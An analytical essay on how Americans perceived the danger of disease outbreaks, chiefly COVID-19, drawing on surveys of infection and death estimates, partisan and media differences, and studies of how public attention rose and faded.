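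A virus as deadly as the one in 1918 would have killed about 1.4 million people in the larger population of 1976. Even a 2 percent chance of that means 28,000 expected deaths, or 2,800 if the virus were only a tenth as deadly. Making a vaccine was therefore reasonable. The decision to start giving it to everyone in October, after months without an epidemic anywhere, was harder to justify. Officials could have stored the vaccine and waited, as some advisers suggested.

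The worry about H1N1 in April 2009 was also reasonable, because early reports suggested a high death rate and nobody could yet correct them. The eventual American death toll was similar to that of a mild flu season, though most of the dead were under 65. With Ebola, by contrast, the facts that should have reassured most Americans about their families were available from the start. Alarm about Zika made sense for pregnant women who lived in or traveled to affected places, and much less sense for others.

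Even a sound policy of taking outbreaks seriously will produce mostly false alarms. If each of four new outbreaks has a 5 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, there is an 81 percent chance (0.95^4) that none will. Four outbreaks without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that people were wrong to worry. They would be stronger evidence if people had thought catastrophe likely each time, but pollsters rarely ask people to estimate a probability.

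An outbreak may also stay small because people reacted to it. In 2014, hospitals isolated Ebola patients and health workers traced their contacts. In 2026, the CDC had 100 people working to monitor passengers for hantavirus. But these measures protect the public whether or not most people are frightened, so they can't justify all of the fear.

### Whether false alarms slow later reactions

Officials often fear that the public will ignore the next warning if the last one was a false alarm. Some evidence from outside medicine supports this. In laboratory experiments that the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984, people told to expect an electric shock that never came reacted with less fear to the next threat. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But Kirstin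 Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that false alarms had little effect on evacuation decisions among residents of the Carolinas who had faced two hurricanes in one summer.

Hurricane and tornado warnings recur in the same places, so people can learn how reliable they are. Outbreaks come years apart and involve different diseases, so people have less reason to judge the next one by the last.

The 2009 survey allows a rough check on whether the failure of 1976 left people old enough to remember it less willing to get a swine flu vaccine. Ibuka and colleagues found almost no correlation between age and interest in preventive treatment (0.02). Older people offered less money for it (−0.13), but age is correlated with many other things, including income. Vaccination rates also show no sign of greater reluctance. About a fifth of Americans got the vaccine in 1976, and about a quarter got one in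 2009, even though most doses arrived after infections had peaked.

Officials seem to have become more cautious after 1976 without becoming slow. In 2009 the government ordered vaccine first and decided later whether to use it, as critics of the 1976 program had recommended. The relatively mild 2009 pandemic also did not prevent alarm over Ebola five years later, though the comparison is a poor test because Ebola is so much deadlier.

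A real disaster may affect later reactions more than a false alarm does. Michigan Public's *COVID is shaping Americans' reaction to Ebola and hantavirus* (2026) reports that news of the Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks brought back painful memories of COVID-19 for many people. This is a journalist's account, and it can't show how much calmer Americans would have been without the pandemic. None of the evidence from outbreaks tracks the same people from one outbreak to the next, so the claim that false alarms make the public slower to react to disease is plausible but largely untested.

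## What Americans believed about the danger of COVID-19

After a series of outbreaks that killed relatively few Americans, COVID-19 killed about 350,000 in 2020. To judge the danger, people had to estimate how likely they were to catch the virus, how likely an infection was to hospitalize or kill someone, and how many people would die nationwide. Many overestimated one of these and underestimated another.

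The errors can go in opposite directions because the death toll is a product:

Deaths = number of people infected × share of infected people who die

Researchers at the CDC estimated that about 53 million Americans had caught the virus by the end of September 2020. About 205,000 had died, or 0.4 percent of those infected. Someone who thought that tests had found every infection, about 7 million in total, and that 1.5 percent of infected people die would estimate 105,000 deaths. They would overestimate the deadliness of an infection almost fourfold but underestimate the death toll by about half. A poll could therefore make them look alarmist or complacent, depending on whether it asked about the risk to an infected person or the national death toll.

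### The first weeks

On March 10, 2020, the United States had 959 known cases of COVID-19 and 28 deaths. By March 16, it had 4,632 cases and 85 deaths. *Know your epidemic, know your response* (Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 5,414 adults conducted that week. They came from a panel that recruits people at random addresses and gives them internet access if they need it.

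| Perceived chance | Average (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Catching the virus within three months | 20 | 10 |
| Dying if infected | 14 | 3.8 |
| Catching the virus and dying within three months | 3.8 | 0.3 |

The researchers calculated the last row by multiplying each person's first two answers. The average result is higher than 2.8 percent (20 percent times 14 percent) because people who thought infection was likely also tended to think it was deadly.

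Respondents' estimates of infection were reasonable. Ciancio and colleagues considered the average estimate of 20 percent consistent with projections in which the virus spread widely but social distancing slowed it. A later study of blood samples suggested that about 8 percent of adults had caught the virus by July, close to the median estimate of 10 percent.

On average, respondents greatly overestimated their chance of dying. Their average estimate of 3.8 percent implies that one adult in 26 would die by mid-June, but the actual figure was about one in 2,200. This comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew in early March how much of the country would stay home. On March 16, researchers at Imperial College London projected 2.2 million American deaths, or about 0.7 percent of the population, if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The average estimate was more than five times that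 projected rate, while the median, 0.3 percent, was less than half of it. A minority of very frightened people raised the average, while almost a third of respondents put their chance of dying at zero.

People became more worried about infection as the week went on. Ciancio and colleagues estimated that each doubling of national cases raised the perceived chance of infection by 3.8 percentage points. Cases doubled a little more than twice that week, which implies a total rise of 8 or 9 points. *Relationships Between Initial COVID-19 Risk Perceptions and Protective Health Behaviors* (Bruine de Bruin and Bennett, 2020) followed the same panel to the end of March. Those who answered before March 13 put their chance of infection at 17.8 percent on average, and those who answered later put it at 24.8 percent. The perceived chance of dying if infected stayed at about 15 percent, which makes sense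 because a rise in cases doesn't make the disease more deadly.

It isn't clear that people were responding to the case counts themselves. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11 and President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, so many other things were changing along with the cases. Different people also answered on different days. People seem to have been responding to something national, because residents of Washington, California and New York, where the virus was already spreading widely, estimated almost the same chance of infection as everyone else (21 and 20 percent), and extra cases in a person's own state had no clear effect on that estimate.

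### Whether people knew their own risk

Garfin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2021) took a more favorable view of the public's judgment in *Risk Perceptions and Health Behaviors as COVID-19 Emerged in the United States*. They surveyed 6,514 adults between March 18 and April 18, 2020. Respondents gave themselves a 22 percent chance of getting sick with the virus within three months, but gave the average American a 35 percent chance. Psychologists call this optimism bias, and it is common with dangers that people feel they can control.

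The researchers compared respondents' estimates of the chance of dying if infected with early fatality rates from China, which were 1.38 percent overall and 13.4 percent for people over 80. They concluded that respondents had only slightly overestimated their own risk but had substantially overestimated the average American's. The averages don't support that contrast, since respondents put their own risk at 16.7 percent and the average American's at 16.9 percent, both about 12 times the overall Chinese rate. The same Chinese research put the death rate at about 0.7 percent when it included undiagnosed infections, and by that measure both overestimates were even larger.

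A better defense of the respondents is that many didn't mean their answers literally. People who say "50 percent" often mean they have no idea. Garfin and colleagues estimated the number of such answers by comparing how many people answered 50 with how many gave answers just above and below it. They warn that the surplus 50s raised some of the averages.

Respondents also got the direction of many differences right. In Bruine de Bruin and Bennett's data, people aged 65 and over thought they were less likely than younger people to catch the virus (17.5 against 22.2 percent) but more likely to die of it (22.8 against 13.3 percent). However, they greatly underestimated the difference in the risk of death. In the Chinese data, people aged 60 and over were about 20 times as likely to die as younger people, while American respondents thought the gap was less than twofold. Most of the exaggeration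 therefore came from younger adults, whose risk of dying was lowest.

College graduates thought infection was more likely than non-graduates did (24.6 versus 19.5 percent), but thought death after infection was less likely (10.5 versus 17.6 percent). Combining the two beliefs into a single "risk perception" score would have hidden both differences.

### How many infected people needed a hospital

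Americans misjudged the severity of COVID-19 throughout 2020. The investment company Franklin Templeton paid for a series of Gallup surveys from July to December, and in the first round 10,014 adults estimated how COVID-19 deaths were distributed by age. Desai (2020), who manages the company's bond funds, reported that on average they attributed about 30 percent of the deaths to Americans aged 44 and younger, when the real share was 2.7 percent. They attributed 40 percent to those 65 and older, half the true share.

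Respondents had volunteered for an online panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country, but the sample is unlikely to explain errors that large. Desai's most dramatic comparison is that the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who worried about serious health consequences was 400 times their share of all COVID-19 deaths. This comparison is worthless because the ratio depends on how narrowly the age groups are drawn. Splitting a group in two would roughly halve its share of deaths without changing its level of worry.

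In December the survey asked what percentage of infected people had needed hospital care. Brookings' *How misinformation is distorting COVID policies and behaviors*, which first reported the result, counted any answer from 1 to 5 percent as correct. Only 18 percent of adults answered correctly, and 35 percent said at least half of infected people had needed hospital care. Half of 53 million infections would have meant more than 26 million patients in a country with about a million hospital beds.

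The range of 1 to 5 percent comes from two estimates that Brookings sets out in an appendix:

| Estimate | Hospitalized | Infected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood samples from dialysis patients, through July | 469,250 | 27.4 million | 1.7% |
| Statistical model by CDC researchers | 2.4 million | 53 million | 4.5% |

Both estimates include infections that no test had detected. Doctors had confirmed only about 4.5 million cases by the end of July, and dividing the same 469,250 hospital patients by confirmed cases gives about 10 percent, six times the rate in the first row. By late November, the CDC's hospital data implied 869,055 patients and the country had about 13 million confirmed cases. The rate per confirmed case had therefore dropped below 7 percent, largely because wider testing had found milder infections. A respondent who remembered a figure of 10 or 15 percent from the spring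 could have been recalling an accurate news report of the rate per confirmed case, not per infection.

The rate also rises with age. The Chinese research that Garfin and colleagues used as a benchmark estimated that about 1 percent of infected people in their twenties needed hospital care, compared with 18 percent of those 80 or older. An elderly respondent thinking of friends her own age would have had good reason to answer above 5 percent. But no choice of age group, date or denominator gives a figure near 50 percent for the general population.

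Some of the 35 percent probably had trouble with percentages. Sixty percent of respondents answered both questions on a short numeracy test incorrectly, and these people overestimated hospitalization the most. But even among those who answered both correctly, only 34 percent chose the right range. The group that said "at least half" also includes everyone who said exactly 50 percent, some of whom may have meant that they didn't know.

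The Washington Examiner's *People overestimate COVID-19, underestimate vaccines* (2021) reported that only 8 percent of adults in an August 2021 Gallup survey correctly identified the hospitalization rate for unvaccinated people, which the newspaper gave as 0.89 percent. That rate is a share of all unvaccinated people, including the many who had not caught the virus, while the 1 to 5 percent from the earlier survey is a share of infected people only. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the danger had fallen.

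### How many people would die

Many Americans overestimated the risk to an infected person, but a large group underestimated the national death toll. *Local Experience, National Media, and Misperceptions of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Beavers and Hochschild 2025) examined Americans' forecasts from between May and November 2020. More than a quarter expected fewer deaths by the end of the year than the country had already recorded on the day they answered. Nearly one in ten expected more than a million, a toll the country did not reach until May 2022.

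The death toll can't fall, so anyone who accepted the official count could see that a forecast below it was impossible. A forecast of a million deaths was only a bad guess, and how bad depended on the date. In mid-May, it required about 4,000 deaths a day for the rest of the year, which was high but not absurd, since deaths had averaged 2,715 a day during one week in April. By mid-November, it required more than 16,000 a day.

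Polls by the research company YouGov for the Economist show the same pattern. When deaths passed 100,000 in late May, 24 percent of Americans expected a final toll below the latest reported number, while 26 percent expected it to double. Mediaite's *Shock Poll* reports that in September, with about 195,000 dead, 65 percent gave a range that matched or exceeded the official count. In early December, with the count at 282,000, YouGov (2020) found that 43 percent expected a toll between 250,000 and a million and 6 percent expected more than a million. About half picked a range the toll had already passed or gave no number.

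Some people who gave impossible forecasts had heard the official count and rejected it. In August, 28 percent of Americans told YouGov that fewer people had died than the government reported, 35 percent said more had died, and 15 percent thought the figures were accurate. Those who suspected an undercount were closer to the truth. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory summarizes a study estimating that official tallies for 2020 and 2021 missed up to 155,000 COVID-19 deaths, many of them outside hospitals, or about 16 percent of the total. Forecasts that were too low against the official count were therefore even further below the actual number of deaths.

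### National news and local experience

Beavers and Hochschild wanted to know when people's forecasts became more accurate. They combined a large survey with infection counts for each respondent's county and a computer text analysis of how much attention national news outlets paid to the pandemic. They expected heavy national coverage and a local outbreak together to correct people's errors.

The results partly supported this. Where local cases were high, heavy national coverage was associated with fewer underestimates and, to a lesser degree, fewer overestimates. But it was associated with more underestimates among people with no local experience of the disease.

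Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. In its simplest form it looks like this:

Chance of underestimating = a + b × news + c × local cases + d × (news × local cases)

Suppose heavy news coverage raised the share of people who underestimated the danger of COVID-19 by 5 percentage points in counties with few cases and lowered it by 7 points in counties with many. The effect of coverage would then differ by 12 points between the two kinds of county (these numbers are invented). If half the population lived in each kind, heavy coverage would lower underestimation by only 1 point on average, and a researcher who ignored local conditions would conclude that the news hardly mattered.

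The pattern probably arises partly because people judge the country by their own surroundings. Stephen Broomell, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Medical Xpress (2021) that for many Americans the worst of the early pandemic "was not in their own backyards". *Perceiving a Pandemic*, a study of 3,956 Americans in April 2020, found that infection rates in people's counties influenced their estimates of the national rate and made those estimates less accurate. A county's rate is a poor guide to the national rate because the virus spread in bursts. An outbreak at one wedding or nursing home could fill a local hospital while the next county had no cases.

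People in counties with few cases may have seen alarming reports every night, looked at a half-empty local hospital, and decided that journalists were exaggerating, while people in hard-hit counties could match the reports to a sick neighbor. This explanation agrees with Pachur's suggestion that people estimate deaths from those among their acquaintances and discount examples from the news. It also qualifies the finding from agenda-setting research that news has the most influence on matters people don't experience directly, because coverage may well have made COVID-19 seem an important issue in counties with few cases while making the reported toll harder to believe.

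Politics could produce the same pattern. In the spring of 2020, the counties with few cases were mostly rural and Republican. National news reported the death counts but also the arguments of politicians who played down the virus, so more coverage could have meant more exposure to those arguments. National coverage, the official count and the time left in the year all changed over time, so something else that changed from month to month could account for part of the effect. County case rates are also an imperfect measure of personal experience, since a person can live in a hard-hit county without knowing anyone who fell ill.

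Other research on local conditions has produced mixed results. In *Learning from Experience* (2022), Hochschild and Beavers matched 22,500 poll respondents to case and death counts in their congressional districts. They report that people in harder-hit districts were less likely to endorse conspiracy theories about the virus, especially if they belonged to neither party. They suggest that anxiety can make people want accurate information more than they want to agree with their side. But *The Role of Race, Religion, and Partisanship in Misperceptions about COVID-19* (2020) found that the number of cases in a person's county was not strongly related to false beliefs. If the effect of local cases depends on how much national news people see, as the 2025 results imply, a study of local cases alone could easily find little effect.

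News sometimes encouraged caution in places the virus had barely reached. *The effect of big-city news on rural America during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) compared 771 similar rural counties and found that people kept more distance from others if their local television came from a harder-hit city. Viewers may trust a familiar local station more than a national network, or feel that a city an hour away is close enough for its outbreak to affect them. The study measured behavior, so these viewers could have become more careful without estimating the national toll more accurately.

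### Party and news source

Democrats and Republicans made different mistakes, and neither party was better informed across the board.

| Belief | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of infected people need a hospital (far too high) | 41 | 28 | Brookings, December 2020 |
| 1 to 5 percent need a hospital (correct) | 10 | 26 | Brookings, December 2020 |
| Flu killed more people than COVID-19 in 2020 (false) | 13 | 41 | Brookings, September 2020 |
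| The official death count is too high (false) | 5 | 50 | Gallup, April 2020 |
| At least 250,000 will die by year's end (correct) | 56 | 13 | YouGov, fall 2020 |

More than a quarter of Republicans greatly overestimated the risk of hospitalization from COVID-19, and Democrats were much closer to the truth about how the disease compared with flu. These figures, from Brookings, don't fit its conclusion that Republicans consistently underestimated the risks and Democrats consistently overestimated them. The parties differed most over the death toll, which reflected on the president. Gallup found in April that 72 percent of Democrats thought the official count was too low. In the fall, 48 percent of Republicans told YouGov (2020) that fewer than 200,000 people would die by the end of the year, though more than 200,000 already had.

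Democrats and Republicans already held different beliefs about the virus on March 7, 2020, when the country had fewer than 300 confirmed cases. According to Hochschild and Beavers, 61 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans agreed that the United States was concealing the true number of deaths. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe that someone had made the virus (57 percent to 38 percent). Knight Foundation's *Republicans still skeptical of COVID-19 lethality* (2020) reports that between late March and mid-April, Democrats and independents increasingly saw the virus as deadlier than seasonal flu, while Republicans' views stayed the same.

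Differences by news source also depended on the question. In the survey of March 10 to 16, people who used Fox News for information about the virus estimated their chance of infection at 17 percent, compared with 23 percent among those who used CNN. The two audiences gave nearly identical estimates of their chance of dying if infected, 14.6 percent for Fox and 14.3 percent for CNN. *Awareness of COVID-19 at the Local Level* found that people's judgments of the pandemic's severity in their own counties followed local case rates, but CNN viewers and Democrats still saw a more severe outbreak than Fox viewers and Republicans.

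### How the sources of concern changed

Most of these surveys questioned each person once, so they can't show whether the same things made people worry in March 2020 and a year later. Johnson, Mayorga and Kim (2023), in *Americans’ COVID-19 risk perceptions and risk perception predictors changed over time*, surveyed the same people up to six times between February 2020 and April 2021. They started with 2,004 adults from an online panel, and about half took part in the last round.

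Perceived risk generally rose over the 14 months, though different measures of it followed different paths. At the start, people saw more danger if they followed news of the pandemic, thought the threat was close in time, or thought it was likely to affect people like themselves. The last two are nearly measures of perceived risk themselves, so they explain less than the statistics suggest. How fast people's concern later grew depended less on following the news than on how soon they had expected the threat, whether infections in their county were accelerating, and how much they believed they knew about how the virus spreads.

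Some of these links reversed over time. Accelerating local cases and confidence in one's own knowledge were each associated with higher perceived risk at one point and lower perceived risk at another. Perhaps people who felt well informed in February 2020 had noticed a distant threat, while those who felt well informed a year later thought they could handle it. The study doesn't establish this explanation, but the reversals show why it is risky to use a survey from one month to explain beliefs in another.

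Cases and deaths were still mounting in every round of the panel survey, so Johnson and colleagues couldn't test whether perceived risk falls when a danger recedes. They also left political ideology out of this analysis because they hadn't asked about it in every round.

Concern also failed to match danger once vaccines were available. Pew Research Center's *Unvaccinated Americans are at higher risk from COVID-19 but express less concern* found that no more than four in ten unvaccinated adults considered the virus a major threat to public health or to their own health. Unvaccinated adults were less concerned partly because people who weren't worried had less reason to get vaccinated.

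### News, self-selection and politicians

The gap between CNN and Fox viewers doesn't prove that either network changed anyone's mind. Ciancio and colleagues adjusted for age, education, state and the day of the interview, but Republicans who already doubted the danger were also more likely to watch Fox. Comparing people who watch the same network reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because viewers still choose their hosts. Brookings cites research showing that social distancing differed even among Republicans who watched Fox News, depending on whether they preferred Tucker Carlson, who warned about the virus early, or Sean Hannity, who dismissed it.

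Other economists used Fox News's historical position in the cable lineup to estimate its effect, since people watch a channel more when it is easier to find, regardless of their views on the virus. They found that greater exposure to Fox led people to cut their travel less after the national emergency began. This is good evidence that the channel affected behavior, probably partly by changing beliefs.

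In December 2020, Franklin Templeton and Gallup researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of several accurate news items, averaging 44 words, before asking about policy. Among Biden voters, support for opening schools ranged from 43 percent after a report of record new cases to 60 percent after a statement by pediatricians in favor of classroom teaching. Among Trump voters, it ranged from 64 to 80 percent. A few sentences could therefore move opinion by about 16 points. But the researchers asked immediately afterward, and they measured support for a policy, which can change without any change in a person's estimate of the danger.

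Politicians' statements explain better than news coverage why the disagreement followed party lines so closely. Trump repeatedly compared the virus to seasonal flu, and many Republicans shared that view. Barrios and Hochberg, in *Risk Perception Through the Lens of Politics*, found that people in counties with more Trump voters searched less for information about the virus and kept less distance from others. This pattern reversed only after conservative politicians had been exposed to the virus and the White House had issued distancing guidelines. The timing fits a response to political leaders, although cases were also climbing quickly by then. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* found that political divisions over the virus were larger in the United States than in the other two. The virus was the same in all three countries, so the difference must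 come from politics, the media or both.

Brookings raises the possibility that some of the party gap was insincere, since a Republican who tells a pollster that flu is deadlier than COVID-19 may only be showing support for his party. Peterson and Iyengar tested this in July 2020, in *Partisan Reasoning in a High Stakes Environment*, by giving people a financial stake in their answers. Republicans and Democrats still disagreed and still preferred different news sources, which suggests that many people meant what they said.

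Cues from politicians can't explain the errors that both parties shared. No prominent politician said that half of infected people needed to be hospitalized, yet 28 percent of Republicans and 41 percent of Democrats believed it. The negative tone of national coverage may have contributed, since reporters described full intensive care units more often than the millions of people who recovered at home. Poor numeracy and undetected infections would have produced much of the same error even if every story had been balanced.

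## How attention to COVID-19 rose and fell

People can think about a virus less each month and still believe it is deadly. Gallup's question about the country's most important problem measures how prominent COVID-19 was in Americans' minds. In early March 2020, 13 percent named it. In the first half of April, 45 percent did, almost the same share that had named terrorism in October 2001 (46 percent). In the previous two decades, only the economy had scored much higher, at 58 percent in November 2008.

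The death tolls at these two peaks were very different. According to McIntyre's *COVID-19* (2021), the virus killed 65,461 Americans in April 2020 alone, about 22 times as many as terrorists killed in all of 2001. But the share of people naming a problem can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't grow in proportion to the deaths the problem causes.

### Mentions and deaths compared

The table below compares Gallup's percentages with average daily deaths. The last column gives the percentage points of concern for every 1,000 deaths a day.

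| Month | Named COVID-19 as top problem (%) | Deaths per day | Points per 1,000 daily deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 45 | 2,182 | 21 |
| January 2021 | 22 | 3,136 | 7 |
| June 2021 | 8 | 342 | 23 |
| January 2022 | 20 | 2,648 | 8 |
| February 2022 | 13 | 1,817 | 7 |
| March 2022 | 3 | 421 | 7 |

The 2021 death rates come from Medical Xpress' *COVID falls from America's #1 cause of death to #7* (2021). The 2022 rates are four-week averages calculated from the National Center for Health Statistics' *Daily Updates of Totals by Week and State* (2022). The March 2022 figure is somewhat too low because death certificates were still arriving when the center published the data.

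Mentions and deaths both fell between January and June 2021, were much higher again in January 2022, and fell over the next two months. But there were only 7 or 8 points of concern for every 1,000 daily deaths in the two later winters, compared with 21 in April 2020. The high ratio for June 2021 means little, because deaths had dropped so far that even a few people still naming the virus could produce it.

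January 2021 was the deadliest month of the pandemic, with nearly 98,000 deaths according to Medical Xpress (2022), yet the share of respondents naming the virus fell from 33 to 22 percent. Gallup's *Americans' Concern Grows About Government, National Discord* (2021) suggests that the new vaccines had given people hope. But most of the interviews took place after the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and mentions of the government rose by 9 points and mentions of national disunity by 7.

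Mentions of the virus fell by about a third in every party group. The drop was largest in percentage points among Democrats, at 18, but that may be only because more of them had mentioned the virus to begin with. Their mentions of government and disunity rose by 11 and 8 points, so these worries may have replaced some of their worry about the virus. The poll can't show how much of the decline came from hope about vaccines and how much from alarm about Washington.

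In early June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, almost as many people had named race relations (19 percent) as COVID-19 (20 percent). By August, UPI (2020) reported, the share naming COVID-19 was back up to 35 percent, and the share naming race relations had nearly halved.

Attention rose again in the summer of 2021. Gallup's *Coronavirus Ticks Up as Most Important U.S. Problem* (2021) puts the share of Americans naming the virus as the country's most important problem at 8 percent in June and 12 percent in July. In August, as the Delta variant spread, the share jumped to 26 percent, higher than in the pandemic's deadliest month. Average daily deaths had fallen to 287 earlier that summer, the lowest since March 2020, according to WTKR, a Virginia television station. By November the share had halved again, to 13 percent, according to Gallup's monthly figures.

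People may have been judging where the pandemic was heading as well as how many people it was killing. In January 2021 vaccines seemed likely to end it, but in August that seemed less likely. This would explain why a smaller danger could cause more concern than a larger one, but it is a guess, because Gallup didn't ask people for their reasons.

The last large drop, from 13 to 3 percent, came between February and March 2022. Weekly deaths fell from about 14,500 in the second week of February to about 3,100 a month later. Russia had also invaded Ukraine, and prices were rising. Gallup's *Inflation Dominates Americans' Economic Concerns in March* (2022) shows mentions of Russia and Ukraine rising from 2 to 9 percent and mentions of inflation from 10 to 17 percent. COVID-19 averaged between 4 and 6 percent over 2022, according to Gallup. In April of that year, it killed just under 13,000 Americans,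 more than four times as many as died in the September 11 attacks.

### The same decline on other questions

The size of the decline depends on the question pollsters asked. AP-NORC's *2022* (2022) reports a December 2021 poll that let people name up to five issues for the government to work on. COVID-19 still came first, but by a smaller margin than a year earlier. In Gallup's poll that month, 13 percent named it, compared with 21 percent who named the government and poor leadership. Many people evidently still thought the virus needed attention but no longer considered it the most important issue.

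Gallup also asks Americans each year to name the most urgent health problem facing the country, which excludes answers such as inflation and politics. Gallup's *COVID-19 Still Widely Named as Biggest U.S. Health Problem* (2021) reports these percentages naming COVID-19 or another virus.

| Group | November 2020 (%) | November 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69 | 47 |
| Democrats | 81 | 57 |
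| Independents | 70 | 42 |
| Republicans | 56 | 45 |

Even on this question, concern fell by about a third in a year, so competition from other national problems can't fully explain the decline. The gap between Democrats and Republicans halved, from 25 points to 12. If people who lean toward a party count as members, the gap in Gallup's 2020 figures was close to the initial 25 points, at 78 to 57 percent.

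In April 2020 Gallup found no notable gap between Democrats and Republicans in how often they named the virus as the country's top problem. By July mentions had risen by 14 points among Democrats, to 38 percent, and hardly at all among Republicans. On the health question, concern then fell after Joe Biden took office, by 24 points among Democrats, 11 among Republicans and 28 among independents. Party loyalty could explain why concern fell more among Democrats than Republicans, since Democrats had more reason to call the pandemic a crisis while Trump was managing it, but it can't easily explain the drop among independents. Vaccines also arrived between the two November polls, and concern had further to fall among Democrats and independents because it started higher than among Republicans.

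On the health question, only 1 percent of respondents named heart disease in 2018, 2020 and 2021, while 18 percent named Ebola in 2014 and 16 percent named H1N1 in 2009. Even when pollsters ask only about health, a new, spreading disease attracts far more attention than one that kills steadily.

### News, Reddit and Wikipedia in the first wave

Monthly polls can't show how people respond to a particular day's news. Gozzi and colleagues used daily data from Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada for February 7 to May 15, 2020. They collected 227,768 online articles and 13,448 YouTube videos from news organizations, 3.8 million comments from Reddit's Coronavirus forum, and 278 million views of related Wikipedia pages.

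In each country, Reddit comments and Wikipedia page views climbed as the virus arrived and then dropped sharply, while news coverage and new cases stayed high. In the United States, weekly news volume had a correlation of 0.79 with new cases and 0.70 with Reddit comments. New cases had a correlation of only 0.16 with comments and 0.08 with page views.

The researchers then compared three models of attention. One used only new cases, one used only the day's news, and the third added the memory term that the Zika researchers had used. The third model is:

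Attention today = a × today's news + b × remembered news + error

Remembered news is again a weighted sum of earlier coverage. A story from k days ago has a weight of e^(−k/τ), and coverage more than τ days old is excluded. The team tried values of τ up to 45 days and kept the value that fitted best.

In the published article, *a* is 1.03 and *b* is −0.51 for American Reddit comments, with a 95 percent interval for *b* of −0.77 to −0.24. An earlier version, *Collective response to the media coverage of COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gozzi, Tizzani and colleagues, 2020), reported 1.07 and −0.48, so revision barely changed the result. The table shows how much of the variation in Reddit comments each model explained, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

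| Country | New cases only | News only | News and memory | b (memory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.82 | −0.41 |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.82 | −0.44 |
| United States | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.89 | −0.51 |
| Canada | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.90 | −0.40 |

The memory coefficient is negative everywhere, the sign of attention saturation.

A simple case shows how it works. Suppose news outlets go from publishing nothing about a virus to publishing one unit of coverage every day, and that τ is 10. To keep remembered news on the same scale as today's news, divide the memory sum by the highest value it can reach when coverage is steady at one unit. The American coefficients then give:

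| Day | Today's news | Remembered news | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.03 − 0.51 × 0.62 = 0.71 |
| 11 and after | 1 | 1 | 1.03 − 0.51 = 0.52 |

Attention halves in ten days even though the outlets publish the same amount. If they doubled their coverage on day 12, attention would rise to 1.55, but ten days later it would settle at 1.04, close to its first-day level. In this example, outlets would have to keep publishing twice as much indefinitely to hold the attention they had on the first day. The units and the value of τ are invented, so only the shape of the decline is meaningful.

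### What the first wave can't settle

The study covers about three months, with one rise in attention and one fall. Almost anything that wore off during the spring of 2020 would make the memory coefficient negative. Curiosity could have this effect, because someone who reads the Wikipedia page on coronaviruses in March has no need to read it again in April, however worried they are.

The low correlation with cases may also be partly due to limited testing. Tests were scarce in the United States when attention peaked in March, so the official count missed most infections. Attention may have followed the actual spread of the virus more closely than it followed confirmed cases.

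The Wikipedia data also do not provide independent tests for the four countries. The team had daily views for each English-language page but not broken down by country, so it split the views according to each country's share of English Wikipedia's monthly traffic. This method makes the American, British and Canadian series rise and fall almost together. The Reddit data are better in this respect, but they come from people who had mentioned where they live, including 13,811 Americans, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and urban.

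It is also uncertain how steady the coverage was. *Pandemic Pulse* (Krieg, Schnur and colleagues, 2020) counted 7.6 million articles on the pandemic from January through May 2020, using a database that monitors news worldwide. Daily output peaked at 123,623 articles on March 18 and then fell steadily, while new American cases kept rising until April 24. Gozzi and colleagues allowed for changes in coverage, but only at the outlets they had selected. If those outlets kept up their coverage longer than the rest, the model's estimate of the effect of saturation would be too high, because part of the decline in attention would have come from people seeing less news.

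Public attention also peaked before news coverage did in Gozzi's data. Saturation could cause that, but so could an event that affected readers and journalists at the same time, such as the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on March 11. The model's good fit is strong evidence that attention tracked news coverage more closely than it tracked confirmed cases, but much weaker evidence that coverage caused the changes in attention.

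People lost interest in some subjects faster than others. The researchers sorted the articles that Reddit users shared into 64 topics. Interest in schools, lockdowns and medical staff rose faster than coverage of them and then fell quickly, while interest in politics, the economy and outbreaks elsewhere followed the coverage. People may have quickly sought out information that affected their daily lives, then soon stopped looking once they had it.

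### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known theory of why public interest in a problem fades is the "issue-attention cycle," which the economist Anthony Downs described in a 1972 essay about environmentalism. The cycle has five stages. In the first, a problem exists, and may be severe, but only experts and interest groups care. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people realize how much money a solution would take and how much they would have to change their own lives.

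Interest then declines. Downs thought that some people become discouraged, others find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then, another issue is usually attracting the public's attention. In the final stage, the problem gets little notice, though it can briefly regain attention. Any agencies or programs created at the height of concern often remain.

Downs described problems that hurt a minority and lack drama. COVID-19 does not fit that description well, because it closed schools and workplaces across the country. *A topic among others* (Harjuniemi, 2022) cites a comparison in which Chinese coverage of the pandemic followed the usual cycle but American coverage stayed high throughout the first months. Gallup's series resembles the cycle in spring 2020 but then departs from it, with new peaks in August 2020, August 2021 and January 2022.

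The theory also groups together several causes of decline that have different implications. People may become habituated, reacting less to the same kind of news after hearing it many times. They may suffer from information overload, when more news arrives than they can take in. They may avoid the news because it upsets them. Or the danger may have fallen, in which case paying less attention is sensible.

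### Whether Americans became numb

Stevens, Oh and Taylor (2021), in *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter*, looked for habituation in 1,465 tweets that linked to news articles about the virus. They sampled about 32 tweets per week from January 1 to December 2, 2020. For each article and tweet, a program calculated the percentage of words that appear on a standard list of anxious words, such as "worried" and "risk".

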